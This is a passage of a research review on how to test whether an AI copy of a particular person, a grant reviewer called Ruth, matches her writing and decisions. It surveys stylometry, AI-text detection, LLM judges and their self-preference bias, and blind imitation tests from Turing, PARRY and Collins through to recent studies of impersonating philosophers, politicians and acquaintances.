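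That model dates from December 2024, so these judges' near-perfect record may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026. Recent machine text still has recognisable traits. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97 per cent of fully AI-written documents and misclassified only one of 9,687 human documents as AI-written. The best models did almost as well on stories that appeared after their training data ended. But a program may detect patterns that even experienced readers would miss.

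### Imitating named authors

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked readers which of two imitations was closer to a particular author, rather than which was written by a machine. They recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes. These writers and several language models produced passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Margaret Atwood. Each passage followed instructions describing the content of a real passage by the author.

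Readers then compared a writer's imitation with a model's, without being told which was which. They judged which was better written and, with the author's original passage in front of them, which better captured the author's style. The 28 writers served as expert readers but never judged their own work. Another 516 readers had a college degree but no special training.

The researchers prompted models with the same material the writers received, 20 excerpts and a description of the author's style. For 30 living authors, they also fine-tuned GPT-4o on each author's complete works, leaving out the passages to be imitated.

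| Readers and question | Chose the prompted model | Chose the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Experts: better written | 27% | 58% |
| Other readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| Other readers: better written | 57% | 70% |

(Chakrabarty and colleagues emphasise odds ratios, which look more dramatic: their figure of 8.16 for the experts' judgments of style corresponds to the 74 per cent here. The percentages for prompted models follow from the odds ratios in the same way.)

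The experts usually rejected the prompted models' imitations, partly because of their clichés. The other readers had no overall preference on style and barely agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.10, compared with 0.58 among the experts, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. But expertise helped only when the imitations had recognisable flaws. The experts preferred the fine-tuned model's work to that of their colleagues. Pangram, a commercial program for detecting AI text, flagged 97 per cent of the prompted passages and only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones.

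The contest was uneven because the fine-tuned model was trained on an author's complete works, while the writers received 20 excerpts. More importantly, both passages in every pair were imitations, so readers never had to pick out the author's own text. The experiment therefore shows that a fine-tuned model can imitate an author better than a trained writer can, but not that it can pass for the author. Chakrabarty and colleagues do cite reporting in The New Yorker that even accomplished novelists struggled to tell fine-tuned imitations from human writing.

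The fine-tuned models did no better for authors who had written more, but all the authors had published books, and Ruth's few hundred short reviews may be too little material. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words with it cost a median of $81 per author. If the foundation fine-tunes a copy on Ruth's reviews, it should expect the prose to convince many readers, including experts. It could also ask one of her colleagues to imitate her from the same archive, which would give a baseline for how often a human impersonator fools the same judges.

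### Measuring style

Long before language models, scholars identified authors by counting words, a method called stylometry. Common words such as "the" and "upon" are especially useful because writers use them without thinking, whatever the topic. In the 1960s, the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used such words to attribute the disputed *Federalist* papers to James Madison rather than Alexander Hamilton, who wrote "upon" far more often. A standard measure is Delta, which the literary scholar John Burrows introduced in 2002. For each of *n* common words, the analyst calculates how many standard deviations a text's rate of use lies above or below the average for a collection of texts. If *t* stands for these scores in the disputed text and *a* for the candidate author's scores, then

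Delta = (|*t*₁ − *a*₁| + |*t*₂ − *a*₂| + … + |*t*ₙ − *a*ₙ|) ÷ *n*

and the likeliest author is the one with the smallest Delta. Suppose reviewers on average write "but" 5 times and "which" 6 times per 1,000 words, both with a standard deviation of 2. Ruth writes them 9 and 4 times, which gives scores of 2 and −1. An unsigned review has rates of 8 and 5, or scores of 1.5 and −0.5, so its Delta from Ruth is (0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.5. A colleague with rates of 4 and 7 has scores of −0.5 and 0.5, and the review's Delta from him is (2 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1.5. The review is therefore closer to Ruth's style. A real analysis would use a hundred words or more and would need long texts, because the rates in a single short review are unreliable.

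A newer method uses a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers, as in retrieval, but trains it to give similar lists to texts that one person wrote in different conversations, and different lists to texts by different people in the same conversation. These lists, called style embeddings, therefore depend more on style and less on topic. A program then compares two lists, *x* and *y*, by their cosine similarity:

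cos(*x*, *y*) = (*x*₁*y*₁ + *x*₂*y*₂ + …) ÷ (length of *x* × length of *y*)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. If an old review by Ruth has the list (3, 4), a new review with the list (4, 3) has a similarity of 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96, and a new review with (5, 0) has a similarity of 15 ÷ 25 = 0.60. The program would attribute the first new review to her.

*Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (Abbas, 2025) compared this method with using a language model, GPT-4o, as the judge. The test used 600 passages from six genres, each paired with its real continuation and one written by a language model. The embedding program chose the continuation closer in style to the passage, while GPT-4o read all three texts and chose the continuation it judged to be human-written. The table shows both methods' accuracy when GPT-4o had also written the false continuation.

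| Genre | Style embeddings | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 70% | 96% |
| Academic writing | 55% | 73% |
| News | 84% | 67% |
| Blogs | 85% | 69% |
| Television and film scripts | 95% | 68% |
| Speech | 100% | 33% |
| All genres | 82% | 68% |

Real speech was informal and loosely connected, while GPT-4o's version was polished. The embeddings distinguished the two every time. GPT-4o mistook the polished version for the real one two-thirds of the time, much as the Czech readers had mistaken smooth text for human text. The embeddings did little better than guessing on academic writing, which is probably the genre closest to Ruth's reviews.

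Even the perfect score for speech does not show that embeddings can recognise an individual, because the only alternative was machine-written text. A transcript of someone else talking might have matched the passage just as well. To test whether embeddings can tell one person from another, the foundation would have to include reviews by Ruth's colleagues among the options.

### Language models as judges

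The newest language models can often name the person who wrote a text. Desai and colleagues gave several of them 15,136 confidential peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, one at a time and without a list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 55 per cent of cases. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, its accuracy rose to 76 per cent when it had the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers, although about 16 per cent of the sampled reviews were by people not on it.

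A model's ability to tell genuine text from forged text depends on how familiar it already is with the person. Fable 5.2 identified 76 per cent of reviews by people it rated as very familiar and none by people it rated as unknown. If Ruth has published little, a model would need samples of her work to judge an AI copy of her.

The models used both the content and the style of the reviews. Fable 5.2 was more often right when its explanation mentioned technical reasoning or references to earlier research, and less often right when it mentioned layout. But some of these clues, such as reviewers citing their own work, have little to do with judgment. In a separate set of public reviews, Fable 5.2 identified 80 per cent of reviewers who cited themselves and 17 per cent of those who did not. When another model paraphrased a set of private reviews to disguise their style, the accuracy of two judging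 models fell from about 41 per cent to about 15 per cent.

Du and colleagues use a language model as judge in their TwinVoice benchmark, which covers Chinese social media users, people writing on Telegram, and characters from eight novels. In some tasks, a model sees a person's earlier messages and picks the person's real reply from four options. In others, it writes a reply itself. GPT-5 then either chooses the most fitting option from the model's reply and three wrong ones, or scores the model's reply from 1 to 5 for similarity to the real reply. GPT-5 chose the best model's replies 48.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, and gave them an average similarity score of 2.13.

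Du and colleagues compared GPT-5's choices with those of human annotators on 50 items for each kind of judgment. GPT-5 agreed with the annotators almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.65 compared with 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance). But the annotators did not know the people either, so the check shows that GPT-5 judges much like a careful stranger, not whether a friend of the person would agree.

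The wrong options also affect the results. Claude Sonnet 4, the best model at picking the real reply, was right 54 per cent of the time on Chinese social media, where the wrong options were other people's real replies. It scored 90 per cent on the novels, where language models wrote the wrong options. It scored 84 per cent on Telegram, where Du and colleagues describe the wrong options as real messages in one place and as GPT-5's work in another. They suggest that real interactions are harder to simulate than fictional ones. A model might also find the right answer among machine-written options by detecting which text is human, without knowing anything about the person. The novels may also have been in Claude's training data.

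### When a model judges text like its own

A language model writes by choosing words it calculates to be likely. If it also rates likely wording higher when judging, it will favour text similar to its own. GPT-5 could then rate a copy of Ruth built on GPT-5 as more faithful than any other judge would.

Abbas's results fit this suspicion. GPT-4o identified the human text 85 per cent of the time when the alternative came from Meta's Llama, but only 68 per cent when the alternative was its own. The two models' imitations were about equally easy to detect using style embeddings, so it is less likely that GPT-4o's were simply better.

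TwinVoice provides weaker evidence. When GPT-5 judged the replies that models wrote, GPT-5-Chat scored 48.5 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 47.9 per cent. When the models had to pick out the real reply, which required no judge, GPT-5-Chat scored 71 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 76 per cent. GPT-5-Chat's lead in the first test is tiny, and writing a reply takes different skills from recognising one. Still, a second judge from another company would be a sensible check, because an overall figure for agreement with humans can hide a bias towards one model.

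Newer models may be less prone to this bias. Desai and colleagues found little sign of it when the judging models gave stories by OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol higher scores for AI authorship than stories by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. But they found a related problem in another experiment. They asked Opus 5.5 to write comments in the style of particular Reddit users, giving it only a username and the name of a forum, then showed it the comments and asked who had written them. For 45 per cent of the 166 users whom it knew well and had identified from real comments, it attributed at least one of its two imitations to the intended user.

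Some of these imitations may have been good, but Opus 5.5 wrote and judged them using the same knowledge of each user, so it could have made the same mistake both times. If it wrongly predicted that Ruth would reject every consortium, it would write a rejection and then judge it typical of her.

A judge from a different company is safer, but the two models may still have similar habits. Desai and colleagues found that the best judges attributed nearly all texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Anthropic's Claude. The researchers think this may be because Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's output.

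To test a judge for bias, the foundation could have two models rewrite 20 of Ruth's genuine reviews in their own words, keeping her verdicts and reasons, and then ask the judge which version of each sounds more like her. Since the content is the same, a judge that consistently prefers its own model's wording is probably biased. Readers who do not know which model wrote which version could check whether that wording is closer to hers.

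### Who wrote the text and what they would decide

Suppose the foundation changes only the last sentence of a review in which Ruth rejected a proposal, so that the review recommends funding. Nearly all the words are still hers, so Delta hardly changes, and a stranger might see nothing wrong. The foundation then asks a language model to rewrite another of her reviews but keep the verdict and every reason. An experienced detector would probably call the result AI. Both answers are reasonable about who wrote the text, but they would lead the foundation to accept the altered verdict as Ruth's and reject the rewritten review, even though it kept her decision.

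Most of these experiments deliberately exclude decisions from the comparison. Russell and colleagues gave the models the titles of the human articles, and Chakrabarty and colleagues told both writers and models what should happen in each passage. Milička and colleagues told GPT-4o that its text need not be factually correct. These controls make the test of writing fairer, because readers cannot identify the forged text by a difference in subject. But a reader can then score perfectly without knowing what the author would think about anything new.

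Desai and colleagues come closer to testing decisions, because they ask separately who wrote a text's prose and who came up with its ideas (its claims, events and organisation). Fable 5.2 averaged 97 per cent accuracy on the ideas in a sample of 860 documents. But it only had to say whether they came from a human or an AI, and any competent reviewer's ideas would count as human. The real replies in TwinVoice sometimes express an opinion, but a model may also recognise them by their tone or vocabulary. Experiments with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's answers, and others in which people chat with an imitation of someone they know, include judges who are familiar with the target.

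To test whether judges can identify Ruth's decisions, the foundation could have the copy write two reviews of each held-out proposal in her style, one recommending funding and the other rejection. Judges would then say which verdict she gave. The same model would write both reviews, so judges could not find the answer by spotting machine-written text. The proposals should have divided Ruth's colleagues evenly, so that judges cannot do well just by telling strong proposals from weak ones.

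## Blind tests using one person's written answers

Judges can identify Ruth's verdict only if they know something about how she decides. So the researchers who ran the first blind tests of imitation, long before a machine could write a convincing review, had to decide who was qualified to judge. They also needed to know how often a human imitator would fool the same judges.

### The human impersonator in Turing's game

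*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a game for three people. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's questions in writing, and the interrogator has to say which is the woman. The man tries to pass for the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

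People usually remember a simpler version, in which the judge has to tell a human from a machine. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby distinguishes the two games in *Validation* (1974), a draft chapter about his own experiments. In the first game, the judge looks for the woman and doesn't need to know that a machine is taking part. The machine succeeds if it misleads judges as often as the man does, so the man's results are the baseline for human impersonation.

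Suppose Ruth's colleagues compare her reviews with another reviewer's imitations, and mistake the imitation for hers 30 per cent of the time. If they mistake the AI copy's reviews for hers equally often, the copy has done as well as a human mimic. Without this baseline, the copy would seem to have failed, because the colleagues were right in 70 per cent of cases.

Colby thought the game was a poorly designed experiment because nobody is a recognised expert on what makes an answer womanly, and because the result depends on how well the man lies. Similarly, a reviewer who is bad at imitating Ruth would set too low a standard for the copy of her.

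### A program that passed for a paranoid patient

Colby chose a subject with recognised experts. His program PARRY simulated a patient with paranoia, and psychiatrists are trained to judge such patients. Colby and Hilf (1972) explain how it worked in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid*. PARRY checked each sentence the interviewer typed for patterns that suggested an insult, a threat or a kindness. Insults raised its anger score, threats raised its fear score, and either raised its mistrust score. Kind or neutral remarks lowered all three. The program then picked a ready-made reply that suited the scores and the topic.

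Eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a real patient by teletype, without knowing that one of the two was a program. Colby and Hilf sent pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists and asked them which interview was with the program. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right. The researchers then asked 100 computer scientists, who might be better at recognising a program, and 32 of the 67 who replied were right, so both groups did about as well as chance.

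This could mean that PARRY was a good simulation or that the test was too easy to pass. To find out, Colby built a version that gave PARRY's replies at random, whatever the interviewer had said. Psychiatrists could not identify the random version either, getting 34 out of 69 right. Colby concluded that a test is weak if a poor model can pass it.

Psychiatrists may have missed the random version because they expect a paranoid patient to be evasive. When one interviewer asked the normal PARRY why it had brought up the criminal underworld, it asked what information he had on it. He took this for the evasiveness he often saw in paranoid patients. Similarly, readers who know that Ruth is blunt and sometimes eccentric may attribute a strange objection from her copy to her character when the copy has misunderstood the proposal.

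More specific questions did reveal differences. Colby asked other psychiatrists to rate the answers on twelve qualities, such as anger, fear and bizarreness. PARRY seemed angrier and more suspicious than the patients and worse at understanding language, while the patients seemed more delusional. The psychiatrists rated the random version worse than PARRY on understanding, disordered thinking and bizarreness. Colby could also learn from these ratings what to improve, which he could not learn from right or wrong guesses about which answers came from the machine.

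Ruth's foundation could borrow both ideas. Judges could rate unlabelled reviews for harshness, attention to budgets and tolerance of risk, and the foundation could compare the copy's average ratings with Ruth's. It could also include a deliberately bad copy that attaches Ruth's real comments to the wrong proposals. If the judges accept these reviews as readily as those from the copy being tested, their approval is little evidence that the tested copy reproduces Ruth's judgment.

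PARRY imitated a type of patient rather than an individual. The psychiatrists had never met the patients in the transcripts, so they could not have said that an answer was typical of paranoia but out of character for a particular patient. There were only three patients, one of whom took part six times.

### Why the judge must have the expertise

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, made the judge's knowledge a requirement of the test. He had spent years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, which are ripples in space-time. He could not do their calculations or build their instruments, but he could discuss their work with them, an ability he called interactional expertise. *Expertise revisited I* (2016) quotes a passage from his fieldwork in which he challenges readers who think they match his interactional expertise to work out what he should say next.

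Collins tested his own understanding of gravitational-wave physics with what he calls an Imitation Game. Physics World's *Spot the physicist* describes it as a kind of Turing test in which a real expert asks the questions. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) recounts two rounds. In the first, a gravitational-wave physicist asked Collins and a second physicist in the field seven technical questions. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers and tried to identify Collins's. Seven could not tell, and the other two mistook the physicist's answers for his.

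By 2015 Collins had less contact with the field and suspected his knowledge had faded. He answered eight new questions, as did three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Several groups then marked the answers without knowing who had written them. The table shows the average totals out of 32.

| Who answered | Marked by gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
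|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The first column shows that Collins could still nearly pass among experts. The third shows why he insists on expert judges. Social scientists with no knowledge of the field gave the physicists 19 points, other social scientists 19, and Collins 20. Because they scored everyone about the same, Collins's score is no evidence that he resembled a physicist.

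General scientific training was not enough either. Collins later asked two physicists from other specialities to mark the answers, and one gave all four groups almost the same score. The other was the only marker to score Collins well below the gravitational-wave physicists, giving him 19 and them 25. Collins was puzzled by this and suspects that style played a part, so a judge may be able to spot an impostor without understanding the subject.

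He marked his own answers four months after writing them and recognised only two, yet he gave himself 28 points where the physicists gave him 25. People write down what they think is right, so they will usually agree with it when they see it again, which could explain the higher mark without vanity. Ruth could prefer her own old reviews for the same reason. She could also prefer a review by the copy because she now agrees with its verdict, even if she would not have reached it at the time.

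Collins also marked the physicists lower than they marked one another. When he looked into it, he found that on one question they were right and he was relying on an explanation that had been correct ten years earlier. A colleague who last sat on a panel with Ruth in 2018 could similarly reject an accurate copy because it reflects a change of mind the colleague never heard about.

Above all, Collins missed a less technical kind of knowledge. In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber published a paper claiming to have found a link between gravitational waves and bursts of gamma rays. The paper looked respectable, but Collins found that he was the only person in the field who had read it, because Weber had lost his credibility. Experts know whom to take seriously, and little of this knowledge appears in print. Ruth may discount a glowing reference because she knows its author praises everyone. A copy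 trained on her reviews could miss this, and so could an epidemiologist judging the copy without knowing the people involved.

These games tested whether Collins could pass as a member of a group. When a machine has to pass as one person, the equivalent rule is that the judges should know that person.

### Daniel Dennett's answers among a machine's

In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) ran a test of this kind with Daniel Dennett, a philosopher who wrote about consciousness and artificial intelligence. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on his works. They then asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model, without selecting the best ones. For each question, judges saw all five answers and tried to identify Dennett's.

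According to Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*, the researchers had earlier trained GPT-3 on Immanuel Kant. Unlike Kant, Dennett was alive, so he could supply real answers and comment on the machine's. He also gave his permission, and the researchers agreed not to publish the generated text without his consent.

The 425 judges came from three groups. The researchers had predicted that one group, experts who knew Dennett's work well, would be right 80 per cent of the time.

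| Judges | Number | Correct | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 51% | 20% |
| Readers of a philosophy blog | 302 | 48% | 20% |
| Ordinary research participants | 98 | 24% | 20% |

The experts' score of 51 per cent was far better than guessing. The psychiatrists who judged PARRY also scored 51 per cent, but they had only two options, so their score was about what guessing would produce. The experts were still wrong about half the time on a subject they knew very well, though the best of them got nine out of ten answers right.

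The blog readers did almost as well. Many of them may have known Dennett's work too, or a general sense of how philosophers argue may have been enough to rule out the worst machine answers. With only 25 experts, the study could also have missed a moderate advantage, but it gives little evidence that closely reading someone's publications makes a judge much better than a well-read outsider.

The ordinary participants' score is harder to compare with the others. They answered only five questions, and they were asked which answer came from an "actual human philosopher", not which one came from Dennett. The gap between them and the experts may therefore reflect the different task as well as what the judges knew.

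On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. According to Vice, they did worst on the question of whether people could ever build a robot with beliefs and desires. Dennett wrote that today's smart machines have no beliefs because they cannot act on them, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to "have a baby". One of the model's answers was that some robots already have beliefs and desires, and it cited the work of the roboticist Rodney Brooks.

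These answers differ in substance as well as in wording. Anyone who mistook the model's answer for Dennett's would have been misled about what he had just said. But it was a reasonable guess, since Dennett had long argued that it can make sense to attribute beliefs to quite simple machines if this helps predict what they do. The researchers did not ask him the question again some months later, so nobody knows how consistently he would have given the same answer.

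Dennett told Vice that most of the machine's answers were "pretty good" but that a few were nonsense or got his views wrong. A few of the best said something "I would sign on to without further ado". He knew which answers came from the machine, so this was a self-assessment rather than a blind test. Experts were marked wrong for choosing a machine answer even if Dennett would have endorsed it, and would have been marked right for finding his real answer through an incidental clue, such as his calling a fellow philosopher by his first name. Their score therefore measures how often they identified the author, and the machine's answers could be closer to Dennett's opinions, or further from them, than that score suggests.

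The test also used an old model, GPT-3, which dates from 2020. In more recent experiments, readers preferred a fine-tuned model's imitations of famous authors to imitations by trained writers. The same experts would probably find Dennett's answers harder to pick out if a model from late 2026 had written the alternatives. Eric Schwitzgebel also stressed to Vice that this was not a Turing test. He suggested that a better test would let someone who knows how chatbots work talk to the machine at length.

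### Politicians on television

Most people who judge a public figure's words know that person only from the news. *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2024) tested a broadly representative group of 948 British adults. The study used 520 answers by 112 speakers from *Question Time*, a BBC programme on which politicians and other guests answer audience questions. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then answered the same questions as each speaker. The only information about the speaker in its instructions was the first paragraph of their Wikipedia article.

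Participants rated how likely an answer was to have really come from the speaker, which the researchers call authenticity, as well as its relevance and coherence. Every difference in the table favours the imitation. The differences are in Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| What participants saw | Authenticity | Relevance | Coherence |
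|---|---|---|---|
| One answer and the speaker's name | 0.66 | 1.23 | 1.25 |
| The real and imitated answers side by side | 0.22 | 0.84 | 1.04 |
| One answer, the name and a short biography | 0.28 | not tested | not tested |

The public thus found the imitated answers more authentic than the real ones, although the advantage was much smaller when people could compare the two or read about the speaker. The real speakers answered live on television, and participants read a transcript. The model wrote about 200 words of tidy prose that kept close to the question. The real answers contained far more phrases such as "I think", but participants did not take this as a sign of the real person. Like the readers who mistook smooth text for human text, they seem to have had a wrong idea of what real answers look like.

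The raters also had no reason to look for fakes, because Herbold and colleagues told them that the answers came from the programme and revealed the use of AI only afterwards. Someone who believes every answer is genuine may rate how well it fits the speaker's public image, which real people's answers often don't match.

Participants rated a real answer as clearly less authentic when the researchers attributed it to a randomly chosen speaker than when it appeared under the right name (*d* = 0.46). But a random swap can give a journalist's answer to a cabinet minister, or a Labour politician's to a Conservative, and participants could notice that mismatch if they knew only the speaker's job or party. To show that participants recognised the individual, the researchers would have had to swap answers between politicians of the same party and similar rank.

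The imitations also often differed from the real answers in content. Participants judged about half of the pairs to be dissimilar in meaning and about a third to be similar. Imitations that were closer in content did not seem more authentic (the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.16). Herbold and colleagues see this as the danger, because a fabricated statement can be convincing even if the politician said something else. An AI copy could therefore be rated as highly authentic and still get the person's position wrong.

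The pattern was much the same in ratings by people who said they knew the speaker fairly well, though there were too few of these ratings for the differences to be statistically significant. These people had seen the speaker in public, which gives much less familiarity than serving on a committee with them.

### One set of answers, shown to friends and strangers

The best evidence on how much it matters whether judges know the person comes from the Individual Turing Test. Guo and colleagues showed the same answers to people who knew the target and people who did not. The target was a volunteer who had contributed more than 72,000 private messages. Half of the 60 questions were everyday ones, such as what news the volunteer had seen recently, and half asked for opinions, such as whether facts or opinions matter more when reading the news.

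The judges saw six answers to each question in random order, one from the volunteer and five from the copies. All five copies were based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model from Alibaba. One was fine-tuned on the messages. Two used the unchanged model but could look things up in the messages, one through a simple search and the other through a memory system called A-Mem. The last two combined fine-tuning with lookup, one with each method.

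Seven judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, and none was an immediate relative. The other five were strangers who had read a profile covering the volunteer's education, work and demographic details. All twelve ranked the six answers by how plausibly they came from the volunteer.

The friends ranked the volunteer's real answer first more often than any other. The strangers preferred the answers of the unchanged model with A-Mem to the real person's, and the difference was highly significant. That copy was in the worst group in the friends' rankings. The friends' favourite copy also used A-Mem, but its model was fine-tuned.

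This is more serious than strangers just being easier to fool, because a builder who relied on them would have chosen the wrong copy. The builder might also have dropped fine-tuning, which made the answers sound right to the volunteer's friends. When the friends compared the two copies that used a simple search, they ranked the fine-tuned one higher 69 per cent of the time.

### Sounding right and having the right opinions

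Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, where the copy needed to be as brief and informal as the volunteer, while access to old messages helped more with questions about opinions. This makes sense because fine-tuning mostly picks up habits that recur thousands of times, such as short sentences. The volunteer may have mentioned a particular opinion only twice in ten years, which is too rarely for the model to learn it well but enough for a search to find it.

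The distinction is less clear in the examples. One question asked whether the volunteer preferred the opportunities of big cities or the slower pace of small ones. The volunteer chose big cities and gave a short reason. The strangers' favourite copy also leaned towards big cities, but added that it sometimes wanted the quiet of a small town. The friends' favourite said that small cities were too slow for it. All three made the same choice, so a judge could only tell them apart by their tone and how firmly they stated it. The copy that was only fine-tuned avoided choosing by saying that both had their appeal, so it failed to match the volunteer's opinion as well as their style.

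Another question asked what films or shows the volunteer liked. The fine-tuned copy named mysteries and science fiction. A copy that searched the messages named action and fantasy and mentioned *The Lord of the Rings*, and a copy that did both named science fiction and mentioned *Interstellar*. Guo and colleagues use these replies to show how style and detail can be combined, but do not say which films the volunteer likes. Naming a title makes an answer sound well informed even if the volunteer's taste has since changed.

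Old messages seemed to become less useful. As the researchers gave their best copy more years of message history, its answers overlapped more with the volunteer's up to about eight years, then levelled off and got slightly worse. The researchers measured this by counting shared words and phrases rather than by asking the judges, so the result may reflect changes in how the volunteer writes more than changes of opinion.

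The friends may also have succeeded largely by recognising the volunteer's writing style. People who have exchanged messages with someone for years know how that person types, and this alone might let them pick out many of the real answers. Guo and colleagues would have needed to rewrite all six answers in a neutral style to find out whether the friends also recognised the volunteer's opinions.

The study copied only one person, and someone who writes more plainly might be easier to copy. It also had only twelve judges. The strangers' preference looks almost certain statistically because the test counts every ranking as separate evidence, but all their rankings came from five people, and another five might have had different tastes. The friends' preference for the real person might disappear with a better copy. Qwen2.5-7B is far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, which may be able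 to get both the volunteer's tone and opinions right. The contrast between the two groups of judges will probably last longer than the friends' success, because even with a better model, strangers would not know what is typical of the volunteer.

### What the judges have to know

The verdict on a copy thus depends heavily on who judges it, but not every kind of expertise helps. Psychiatrists did no better than computer scientists with PARRY, and experts on Dennett did only slightly better than blog readers. Gravitational-wave physicists and the volunteer's friends did much better than outsiders. A likely reason is that their knowledge matched what they had to recognise, which was knowledge of physics for the physicists and someone they knew for the friends. Understanding paranoia could not help the psychiatrists much when both transcripts seemed paranoid.

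This suggests that Ruth's copy should be judged by people who have argued with her about proposals and read her reviews as they came in. An expert on grant reviewing would be in the same position as the psychiatrists, because both Ruth and the copy will sound like grant reviewers. Someone who has studied her published articles would be in the same position as the experts on Dennett. The foundation should report each group's results separately, since an average over ten strangers and three close colleagues would mostly reflect the strangers.

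If the foundation wants to know whether rejected applicants who have never met Ruth would suspect that a machine wrote their reviews, it should still ask strangers like them. The same test would show how easily someone could use the copy to forge a statement by her, but not whether the copy decides as she does.

None of the three experiments with language models included a human impersonator, so they lack the comparison Turing started with. One of the volunteer's friends could have answered the 60 questions as the volunteer, and one of Dennett's former students could have written a sixth answer to each question put to Dennett. If judges had confused these answers with the real ones as often as they confused the machine's, the machine would have imitated its target about as well as a person close to them.

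The judges in all three experiments also had to judge answers to questions that someone else had chosen. Ruth's colleague might doubt a review that supports a big consortium and want to ask what would have changed the verdict. Colby and Hilf showed their judges only transcripts, and admitted that PARRY would have failed if people who knew both psychiatry and computing had interviewed it.

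## Blind tests in live conversation with people who know the person

A judge who can ask questions has an advantage over one who reads a transcript, because they can follow up on an answer that seems odd. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, measured this advantage in ordinary Turing tests, where the judge doesn't know the person. They took 500 transcripts in which an interrogator had questioned either a person or a program, and had 109 students read 50 transcripts each. The interrogators had been right 64.8 per cent of the time, but the students were right only 48.6 per cent of the time. The most convincing version of GPT-4 had passed as human with about half of its interrogators. It passed with 78 per cent of the students, who recognised real people as human only 58 per cent of the time.

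The chance to ask questions probably helped the interrogators. The students did about as well as the interrogators at recognising real people and ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s, and fell behind only with the GPT models. That makes it less likely that the students were just worse judges, even though they took part for course credit and the interrogators had responded to advertisements on social media. The interrogators could also see how long each reply took, which a transcript doesn't show.

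With better models, questioning is not enough if the judge doesn't know the person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), interrogators had to say which of two strangers was human. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a persona, interrogators picked it as the human over the real person in 111 of 147 games. Many could give no reason beyond a gut feeling.

### Three-minute chats with copies of friends and relatives

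In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) built AI copies of 12 people and recruited 114 participants who knew one of them, from casual contacts to close family. In each chat, a participant exchanged messages for three minutes with either the real person or a copy. The participant then rated their partner from 1 (definitely AI) to 7 (definitely human) and learned which it was before the next chat.

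Every chat started from one of 120 topics. Some topics, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, mainly tested style. Others, such as the person's favourite holiday, required personal knowledge.

The researchers made some copies by prompting large commercial models and others by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on the target's messages. All the copies in the table had a memory system, which summarised years of messages and looked up relevant events during the chat.

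| Chat partner | Judged to be the real person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 5.4% |
| o1, prompted | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 25.0% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on 500 examples | 25.4% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on 4,000 examples | 35.1% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on the full set of messages | 44.4% |
| The real person | 70.5% |

The participants rejected the real person in almost three chats out of ten, so even a perfect copy would probably not have scored much above 70 per cent. The best copy scored 26 points lower than that. It was still much more convincing than the prompted models, although Llama is far smaller and the fine-tuning cost less than $5.

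However, the comparison put the prompted models at a disadvantage. They were given only one conversation of 15 to 38 messages as an example of how the target writes, while the best Llama copies had learned from an average of about 13,000 examples. The prompted models sounded too polished and enthusiastic, which a larger sample of the target's messages might have partly corrected.

The memory system raised the fine-tuned copy's average rating on personal topics from 3.50 to 4.17 but lowered its rating on style topics from 3.48 to 3.19. Shi and colleagues noticed that copies sometimes forced remembered details into conversations where they didn't belong. A copy of Ruth with access to her archive might bring up her failed trial in every review, although Ruth would mention it only when a recruitment plan reminded her of it.

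### Errors that acquaintances accepted

The published chats show that a copy could pass while talking nonsense. One participant asked which class their friend had regularly skipped. The copy said it had skipped an "insane" number of classes, then that it had skipped only homework, and finally that its answer was "none". The participant gave it 7 out of 7 and praised it for reflecting what they knew about their friend.

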